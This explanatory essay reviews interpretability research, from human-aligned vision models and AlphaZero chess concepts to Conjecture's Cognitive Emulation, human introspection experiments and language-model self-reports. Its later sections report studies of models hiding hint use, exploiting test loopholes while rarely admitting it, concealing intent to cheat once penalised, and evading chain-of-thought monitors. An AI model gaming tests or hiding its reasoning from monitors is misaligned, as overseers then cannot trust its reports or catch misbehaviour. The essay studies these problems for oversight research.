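If networks group things differently from people, engineers can try to correct them. Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels*, did this in three steps:

1. They adjusted the internal numbers of a large vision model so that its odd-one-out choices matched the human choices in THINGS more closely. This "teacher" reached 61.7% accuracy, not far below the limit of about 67%.
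2. They used the teacher to sort about a million photographs into 500 clusters, then drew 10 million triplets, each with two images from one cluster and one from another. The teacher gave a probability for each possible pair, which also recorded how uncertain people would probably be.
3. They trained other vision models to reproduce these probabilities.

The researchers also collected new human judgements at three levels of detail. The table shows the range of model accuracies before and after this training, with the level of agreement among people in the last column.

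| What the triplet tests | Before | After | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broad differences between categories | 36–57% | 66–69% | 62% |
| Fine differences within a category | 46–63% | 59–63% | 66% |
| Boundaries between categories | 70–94% | Up to 93% | 89% |

A model can score higher than people because the researchers compared it with the majority's answer, which individuals often do not give. The models improved most on triplets that test broad distinctions. Their uncertainty also came to resemble people's. On these broad triplets, the correlation between the models' uncertainty and how long people took to answer rose from at most 0.18 to about 0.5.

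Training on human judgements also improved performance on other tasks. When models had to learn to classify images from a single example of each class, accuracy improved in 32 of 40 combinations of model and dataset. On photographs that are unusually difficult for networks, accuracy rose by up to 9.5 percentage points.

The best argument that this training also helps interpretability is that it corrects mistakes like those in the "animal" dimension. Before the training, one model represented lizards much like some plants and fruits, because they had similar textures, colours or backgrounds. Afterwards, it represented lizards more like other animals, so an analyst who labelled part of that model "animal" would probably be wrong less often.

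But these measurements concern agreement and performance, not whether people can read the models' concepts. Muttenthaler and colleagues describe the work as paving the way towards more interpretable systems. However, the first step adjusts the teacher by replacing each internal number with a weighted mixture of the old ones, which can make similarities more human-like without making any individual number easier to name. To test readability directly, researchers could label dimensions in the same model before and after training, then ask people to predict how each version will respond to new images.

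Closer agreement with human judgements is not always desirable. The researchers note that these judgements contain flaws and contradictions, and may vary between individuals and cultures. A model that copied human mistakes could be easier to predict but worse at its task.

### Chess concepts from a system with no human games

AlphaZero, a program from Google DeepMind, is a good test of whether a model must learn from people to have readable concepts. It learned chess by playing against itself, without training on human games, but *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* found that researchers could accurately read many human chess concepts from its internal activity.

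In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked for concepts that chess players did not already have. They assumed that a concept corresponds to a set of weights, most of them zero, that converts the activity of AlphaZero's network into a single score. AlphaZero chooses a move by exploring many possible continuations of the game. For each candidate concept, the researchers looked for weights that gave the continuation AlphaZero preferred a higher score at each step than the continuations it rejected.

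Suppose three units have activities of 3, 1 and 2 in the preferred line, and 1, 1 and 4 in a rejected line. Putting all the weight on the first unit separates the two lines, because 3 is greater than 1. The real search involved thousands of units and compared several moves in each line.

This produced many candidates, some of which applied to only one position. To find concepts that could be taught, the team collected other positions in which the same weights separated good lines from worse ones. They used some of these positions to train an early version of AlphaZero that had chosen the same move as the final version less than 20% of the time. They then tested this student on the remaining positions and compared its progress with a student trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games. This stage eliminated 97.6% of the candidates.

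The team then tested whether each concept was new by trying to reconstruct its weights from patterns in AlphaZero's games and, separately, from patterns in grandmasters' games. They kept a concept only if AlphaZero's games gave the better reconstruction, which eliminated 27.1% of the remaining candidates. About 17 of every 1,000 original candidates would survive both stages.

Finally, the researchers tried to teach 13 of these concepts to four grandmasters, all current or former world champions. Each grandmaster solved puzzles based on three or four concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and then solved new puzzles based on the same concepts. The researchers never told them which concept a puzzle belonged to. A solution counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

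| Grandmaster | Correct before study | Correct after study |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together, the four grandmasters solved 13 of 52 puzzles before studying the solutions and 24 of 51 afterwards. Performance improved for eight concepts, stayed the same for three and got worse for two. Schut and colleagues call this a proof of concept, which seems right for a study of four people. The later puzzles may have been easier, or studying the solutions may simply have encouraged the grandmasters to consider stranger moves. A comparison group that studied unrelated AlphaZero positions would have helped to rule out these explanations.

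In one puzzle, the grandmaster moved a bishop straight to a natural square in the centre. AlphaZero first moved it further forward, which invited Black to attack it with a pawn, and then retreated to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The pawn's advance weakens the position of Black's king, so White can later give up the queen and still have the better position. White would be losing if the pawn had not advanced.

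Another puzzle based on the same concept involves giving up a pawn on the other side of the board. The researchers say it is not immediately clear what the two puzzles have in common, and they find such concepts hard to label without oversimplifying them. Yet the grandmaster who studied this concept went from solving none of four puzzles to two of four.

Here, a person became somewhat better at predicting the system's moves without having a name for the concept, although a world champion could also have found some of these moves by calculation alone. This is almost the reverse of VGG-16's "animal" dimension, which people could name but whose name led to wrong predictions. Being able to predict what a system will do is more useful to an auditor than being able to name its concepts.

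So a model does not have to learn from people for them to understand some of its concepts. However, AlphaZero plays a game that people have studied for centuries, and the people who learned from the puzzles were among the best players in the world. An ordinary player might have learned nothing from them.

### Do good learners converge?

One explanation for the human concepts in AlphaZero is that they are useful to anyone who plays chess well. The rules make king safety important whether a person or a program is playing. If the world has a structure that any good learner must discover, capable models should learn many human concepts and should become easier to interpret as they improve.

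*Characterizing Universal Object Representations Across Vision Models* provides some of the best evidence that models with humanlike similarity judgments have readable concepts. It compares interpretable dimensions from 162 vision models and finds that many recur from model to model, and that these are the easiest for people to interpret. The more widely shared half of each model's dimensions predicted people's odd-one-out choices 42% of the time, compared with 37% for the other half. No single aspect of the models' design or training explained why some dimensions recurred. These results support convergence, but 42% is much closer to guessing than to the limit of about 67%.

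Models that perform better do not necessarily agree more with people, either. *Human alignment of neural network representations* (Muttenthaler, Dippel and colleagues, 2022) found that a vision model's size and architecture had essentially no effect on its agreement with human judgements, while its training data and objective mattered much more. The models represented some human concepts well, such as food and animals, but not others, such as royal or sports-related objects.

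Evidence from language models is less independent. *Large language models partially converge toward human-like concept organization* reports that these models organise concepts in much the same way as knowledge bases such as WikiData. But they learned from text by people who already organise concepts that way, so much of the similarity could come from the text. AlphaZero learned without human text, so the human concepts in its network are stronger evidence for convergence.

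Chess also provides evidence on the other side. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) studied a 270-million-parameter transformer that plays at grandmaster level. They detected human concepts such as control of the centre in its early layers with up to 85% accuracy. In the deeper layers, which they say drive its superior play, accuracy fell to between 50% and 65%. Human concepts may therefore describe a strong model's early processing better than the later processing responsible for its strength.

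### New words for a model's concepts

Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) argue in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* that convergence will not solve the problem. They point out that networks respond to tiny changes in an image or prompt that mean nothing to a person. They also expect the gap to widen as machines surpass people, because a superhuman system will use ideas that nobody has had. They recommend inventing new words for a model's concepts. Kim also worked on the AlphaZero study, so the two papers are not independent.

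A new word, like McDermott's neutral name for a program's main loop, could protect analysts from their own expectations. Researchers called one unit in an OpenAI model the "sentiment neuron" because its activity tracked whether a text was positive or negative. Hewitt and colleagues would call it something like "sentiment-M", with the M for machine, to remind people that it probably differs from human sentiment in ways nobody has yet discovered. If researchers had given VGG-16's "animal" dimension a new name, they would have had less reason to assume that cages scored low.

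One objection is that ordinary language is enough, because a longer phrase can describe any new idea. Hewitt and colleagues accept that this may be possible but think it would be too cumbersome. Someone without the word "house" could describe a house each time, but would find it hard to form words like "houseboat". They also concede that people can refer to a concept without understanding it. For example, "Sentiment-M" is only a placeholder until someone finds out when the neuron is active.

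They tested the idea by adding new words to a language model's vocabulary and training only the numbers that represent those words. One word let users control the length of the model's responses, and another made the responses more varied. Both let people specify what they wanted more precisely. They also trained a word for what the model treats as a good response, to help people see what kinds of response it favours. That word is closer to what an interpreter needs, but showing that people understand it would require testing whether they can predict the model's preferences in new cases.

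People would also need time to learn the vocabulary. Each grandmaster studied only three or four concepts, in a game they had played for most of their lives. The tool that Lindsey and colleagues used on Claude 3.5 Haiku has 30 million features. Even if only one in a thousand needed a new word, an analyst would have 30,000 words to learn, and might have to start again with the next model.

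## Whether a system that reasons like a person would explain itself correctly

Hewitt and colleagues want people to learn the machine's concepts, whereas the AI safety company Conjecture proposed in 2023 that engineers build AI that thinks in human steps so that people can follow it. Whether Conjecture's approach would work depends partly on how well people understand their own thinking. Psychologists have found that people often explain a choice fluently with reasons that had little influence on it. Language models, which learned to explain themselves from human writing, often do the same.

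### Good at chess for human reasons

Conjecture's *Cognitive Emulation* (2023) describes the goal as systems that are "good at chess for the same reasons humans are good at chess". Conjecture wanted to reproduce the steps of human thought, and did not care whether a neural network or ordinary code carried them out. It did not want to simulate neurons, and expected a simulated brain to be another black box.

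Conjecture used "Magic" to mean any computation that works without anyone knowing how. Developers would use as little of it as possible and record where they used it. Conjecture compared this to the programming language Rust, which protects against certain memory errors by default. Programmers who need to bypass that protection must mark the code "unsafe", so anyone looking for such an error knows where to look first.

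The systems' abilities would also stay within the human range, because laws and institutions are designed for those with roughly human abilities. Conjecture's *An introduction to Cognitive Emulation* (2023) sketches how this might work. Engineers would break a task into explicit steps and build a library of routines, each no more capable than a person. Small models trained for particular jobs would do the steps that ordinary code could not. The system would contain no autonomous agents and would not be trained end to end, and a person would stay involved throughout. Users could read how the system worked and edit the steps.

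Conjecture also proposed testing whether these systems could replace the people an organisation relies on without drastically changing how it behaves. Passing this test would be useful evidence about safety but weak evidence about how the systems reason, since two systems can behave alike and work differently inside, as the simulated crab circuits did.

Conjecture left most of the technical detail out of the proposal because, it said, other companies were racing to build the most powerful AI they could. Some commenters on the forum LessWrong welcomed an approach so different from the others, while one thought *Cognitive Emulation* read like a wish rather than a research agenda. Another pointed out that a system built from several components is not automatically interpretable, and that a system can produce a readable plan without being interpretable. This second point turned out to matter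 a great deal for language models.

### What Conjecture built

*A Roadmap for Cognitive Software and A Humanist Future of AI* (2024), by two of the company's founders, Leahy and Alfour, gives the fullest account of the work. Leahy and Alfour had released Tactics, a platform for writing programs that call language models, and CTAC, a programming language for the same purpose that they called an early proof of concept. Conjecture published tutorials that used Tactics to make a text-based game and a copy of the web game Infinite Craft.

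One of their examples is a single line of code that asks a language model for a random fluffy mammal and stores the answer. Suppose the answer is "rabbit", and the next line asks for a story about that animal. Anyone can see why the story is about a rabbit, and can correctly predict that changing the stored word to "otter" will produce a story about an otter. Knowing where the Magic is in the program is a real advantage, but nobody can see from the program why the model chose a rabbit.

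How much this helps depends on how the work is divided between ordinary code and a language model. If a program checks an invoice by comparing two totals in ordinary code, a person can read the whole decision. If it uses a language model to judge whether the invoice looks suspicious, the program is just as short and readable, but the decision happens inside the model and a person can't read it there.

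Leahy and Alfour also discuss how to scale up such systems. They were inspired by Voyager, a program in which GPT-4 plays Minecraft by writing short pieces of code, called skills, that can reuse earlier skills. A person can read each skill, unlike a change to a network's weights. But the library of skills became untidy as it grew. Early skills had sensible names such as "craftChest", while later ones included "catchFiveFishSafely" and "mineFiveCoalOresV2". A library with thousands of overlapping skills would be hard to follow even if each one were readable, so Leahy and Alfour wanted stricter programming languages and better debugging tools to keep it in order.

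For the Magic that remained, they wanted to train a language model on general patterns first, then add facts one at a time and check what it learned from each. This would have been too expensive, so they worked on adjusting existing models instead. Reverse engineering everything already inside those models seemed hopeless to them.

Cognitive Emulation was the last of the roadmap's five phases. The founders said they had already done a fair amount of work on it, but they postponed explaining what human cognition is and how to reproduce it. In March 2026 Leahy announced that the Conjecture project was ending. ControlAI's *Connor Leahy* lists him as its US Executive Director, working on policy. Companies close for many reasons, so this is not much evidence against the idea. It does leave the idea largely untested, since what Conjecture released was a set of tools for writing readable programs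 around ordinary language models.

### Stockings, detergent and faces

Conjecture conceded in a footnote that much of human intuition is also Magic. *The Opaque Nature of Intelligence and the Pursuit of Explainable AI* (Thomson, van Stein and colleagues, 2023) follows the psychologist Daniel Kahneman in distinguishing fast, automatic thinking from slow, deliberate reasoning, and lists grandmaster chess among the skills that practice makes automatic. A system that played chess well by thinking as a grandmaster does would therefore be hard to interpret exactly where the grandmaster is best, which makes Conjecture's concession bigger than it looks.

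People may not notice that they lack access to these processes, because they can nearly always produce a reason. *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) presents the classic evidence. In one experiment, shoppers examined four identical pairs of nylon stockings laid out in a row and said which was the best. They preferred the pair on the far right to the one on the far left by almost four to one. None of them mentioned position when explaining their choice, and nearly all denied that it might have had an effect when the researchers asked directly.

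In another experiment, students memorised word pairs and later answered seemingly unrelated questions. Some had learned the pair "ocean–moon", which was meant to make them think of Tide when asked to name a detergent. Across all the word pairs, this prompting doubled the frequency of the intended answers, from 10% to 20%. The students mostly explained their answers in other ways, for example by saying that Tide was the best-known brand or that their mothers used it.

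Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people often do not observe the causes of their behaviour. Instead, they infer a plausible cause from their culture's shared beliefs about behaviour, much as an onlooker would. Nisbett and Wilson cited experiments in which outsiders who guessed what would influence a judgement gave much the same answers as the people who had made the judgement. On this view, a person's explanation is right when the shared belief happens to be right. Shoppers who pick the cheapest of four different products and say the price was the reason may well be correct, though perhaps not because they observed the cause.

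A possible weakness of the stockings experiment is that it shows an effect on a whole group, so any particular shopper might have picked the right-hand pair for the reason they gave. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) avoided this problem in *Failure to Detect Mismatches Between Intention and Outcome in a Simple Decision Task*. They showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. On some trials, the experimenter handed over the chosen photograph and asked for the reasons. On three of the 15 trials, the experimenter used a conjuring trick to hand over the other photograph.

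People noticed the swap at the time on about 13% of these trials. Even the most generous count, which included people who said afterwards that they had suspected something, was no more than 26%. When they missed the swap, people explained why they had chosen a face they had actually rejected. Some gave details that could only have come from the wrong photograph. One man said he liked earrings, but the woman he had chosen was not wearing any. Raters found no clear difference in emotion, detail or certainty between these explanations and those for real choices.

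The effect, known as choice blindness, occurs with taste and smell as well as photographs. In *Magic at the Marketplace* (2010), Hall, Johansson and colleagues had shoppers taste two jams or smell two teas, pick a favourite, and then try it again. The researchers had secretly switched the samples, and shoppers noticed no more than a third of the switches.

A fluent, detailed and confident explanation is not evidence that a person has access to the real cause of their choice, because people produce equally good ones when the explanation cannot be true. This doesn't prove that people's explanations of their real choices are wrong. The man with the earrings might have correctly explained a choice that hadn't been swapped.

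### When people's reports are reliable

The strongest defence of introspection is that these experiments ask people why they preferred something, which people are bad at explaining, but people may be much better at saying what they are currently thinking. Ericsson and Simon (1980) argued in *Verbal Reports as Data* that people can accurately report information they are paying attention to while they work on a problem. Someone multiplying 17 by 6 in their head might say "ten sixes are 60, seven sixes are 42, so 102". Those numbers are steps in the calculation, so a listener who heard 48 instead of 42 would correctly predict the answer 108.

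Thomson and colleagues agree that thinking aloud can be informative in complex mathematics, though the reports are always incomplete because people cannot say everything while concentrating. They add that people may hide their motives, lack the words for their thoughts, or find it unnatural to voice them.

Better questions may help too. In *A Gap in Nisbett and Wilson's Findings?*, Petitmengin, Remillieux and colleagues (2013) repeated the photograph experiment. Without help, people detected 33% of the swaps. When an interviewer first guided them through a careful description of how they had made the choice, they detected 80%. The interview may just have made them remember the face better. That would still improve their explanations, but it would not show that they had observed the causes of their preference.

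Conjecture could also reply that it does not need introspection, because its proposal relies on people's long experience of how other people behave, including how they fail. A shopkeeper who has noticed that goods on the right sell well can predict what customers will do, whatever reasons they give. If an AI had the same habits as people, this experience would apply to it too.

This is a good argument for predictability, but it works only where the system resembles a person. Experience of people would not help much with a system that reasons in human steps at a thousand times human speed, or one whose steps call a language model that makes its own peculiar mistakes. The argument also gives up part of the original promise, because the system would be familiar without being interpretable. A shopkeeper can likewise predict customers from their past behaviour without learning how they think.

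One of the LessWrong commenters pointed instead to engineers' complete access to an emulation's connections, but engineers also have complete access to the connections in an ordinary network.

### A model that described carrying the one

Researchers can check a language model's explanation against its mechanism, which Nisbett and Wilson could not do with people. Lindsey and colleagues used their attribution graphs to study how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59, and found two paths working in parallel. One estimated the total, while the other worked out the last digit from 6 + 9, which ends in 5. If the estimate is about 92, the nearest number ending in 5 is 95, the right answer.

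When asked how it had got 95, the model described the method taught in schools, which is to add 6 and 9 to get 15, carry the 1, and then add the tens. The graph did not show this procedure. The model had presumably learned to describe addition from people's descriptions of it, and had learned to do addition separately, because training rewarded correct answers however the model reached them.

The two accounts make different predictions about what would happen if a researcher shifted the estimate from about 92 to about 72 and left the last digit alone. If the account from the graph is right, the model should answer 75. The school method contains no estimate, so someone who believed the model's explanation would have no reason to expect the answer to change.

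This is close to Nisbett and Wilson's theory of how people explain their own behavior. The model's explanation matches what an outsider would guess because both draw on the same shared beliefs about how addition works. Making a model's explanations more human would therefore not make them more accurate, and could make the errors harder to spot. The same risk applies to the self-reporting agent that Albarracin and colleagues proposed, if a language model turns the agent's beliefs into sentences.

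### Can models observe their own states?

Some experiments suggest that models have a limited ability to report on themselves that does not come from human text. In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) trained models to predict their own answers to hypothetical questions, such as the second letter of the word they would produce next. They then trained a different model to predict the first model's answers from a record of its behaviour. The Llama 3 model with 70 billion parameters predicted its own answers correctly about 49% of the time, while GPT-4o, a stronger model, predicted them correctly only about 32% of the time. Llama therefore had an advantage over an outside observer, whereas the people Nisbett and Wilson studied had little or none. But the advantage appeared only on simple tasks, and predicting an answer is easier than explaining it.

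In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2025) tested models' access to their own internal states more directly. He recorded the pattern of activity a model produces for a concept, added it to the model's activity during an unrelated conversation, and asked whether the model noticed an injected thought. Because he had chosen the concept, he knew what a correct report would be. Claude Opus 4.1, one of the best models he tested, detected and named the concept about 20% of the time with the most favourable settings.

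Another of his experiments resembles the one with the swapped photographs. He put an out-of-place word into the model's reply and asked the model whether it had meant to write that word. The model normally said the word was an accident. When he also added the pattern for that word to the model's earlier activity, the model was more likely to say it had meant to write the word, and it sometimes made up a reason. The model's answer therefore seems to depend on its earlier internal activity, but the reason it gives can still be invented.

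A 20% success rate is scientifically interesting but far too low for an audit. Opus 4.1 is no longer a leading model, and newer ones may do better. A more lasting limitation of the method is that researchers could tell accurate reports from inaccurate ones only because they had set the internal state themselves.

### Reasoning written before the answer

The explanation about carrying the one came after the answer, so it could not have affected the answer. Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, which is more like thinking aloud. The text can be part of the computation, because the model takes what it has written as input when it produces the next word. If it writes "7 × 6 = 48" and then uses the 48, the mistake in the text explains the mistake in the answer.

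But the model can also use information that it never writes down. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) asked models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured answer A. When the hint caused a model to switch to the suggested answer, they checked whether its written reasoning mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39% of the time. The design resembles that of the stockings experiment, with the advantage that researchers can ask the same model the same question without the hint.

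The unfaithful reasoning tended to be longer than the faithful kind, so an auditor could not use detail as a sign of honesty, just as the raters in the photograph experiment could not.

The researchers also trained models on tasks with a loophole that earned a high score for a wrong answer. The models learned to exploit the loophole in nearly every case, but mentioned it less than 2% of the time in most of the tasks. This is more worrying than the hint results, because exploiting a faulty test is the sort of behaviour an auditor would most want to find.

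A fair objection is that the models could use a hint without writing anything down. *When Chain of Thought Is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* (Emmons, Jenner and colleagues, 2025) argues that written reasoning is much better evidence when a task is too hard to do without it. A model that has to keep intermediate results in the text cannot easily leave them out, just as a person doing long multiplication needs paper. In that paper's experiments, the models could hide their reasoning from a monitor only with a lot of help. So written reasoning can be worth reading even if it is incomplete, particularly for long and difficult plans.

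The value of a model's stated reasoning as an explanation depends partly on how developers train the model. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025), Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI found that a model's reasoning often stated its intention to cheat on programming tasks. When they penalised such statements, the model learned to keep cheating without stating the intention. If developers train a model to produce reasoning that people approve of, the reasoning may no longer reflect what the model does.

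Monitorability is how well someone can detect a model's behaviour by reading its written reasoning. In September 2026, OpenAI said that monitorability had fallen in GPT-6 Astra. An auditor therefore cannot assume that a model's written reasoning will be as informative as its predecessor's.

### Familiar explanations and true ones

Human-like reasoning could make a system's explanations familiar to people. It could also make them true of the system, so that people can use them to predict what it will do. People who argue for human-like reasoning tend to treat these two benefits as one.

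Familiar explanations are useful even when they misdescribe how a model reached its answer. The school method of carrying the one proves that 36 + 59 = 95, so a person can use it to check the answer even if the model computed it another way. That may be enough for a doctor who wants to know whether a diagnosis is justified or an engineer checking a calculation, but not for an auditor who wants to know how the model will behave on the next million problems, or whether it has found a loophole in a test.

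A true explanation can also be unfamiliar, as the unnamed chess concepts from AlphaZero were.

Conjecture's readable programs come closest to offering explanations that are both familiar and true. When a program rejects an invoice because two totals differ, anyone who has checked a bill will recognize the comparison, and the explanation is true because the computer runs that very step. It would be just as true if an engineer had written unfamiliar steps, as long as those were the steps that ran. A language model could describe its decision in the same familiar words, but the description might not match how it reached that decision.
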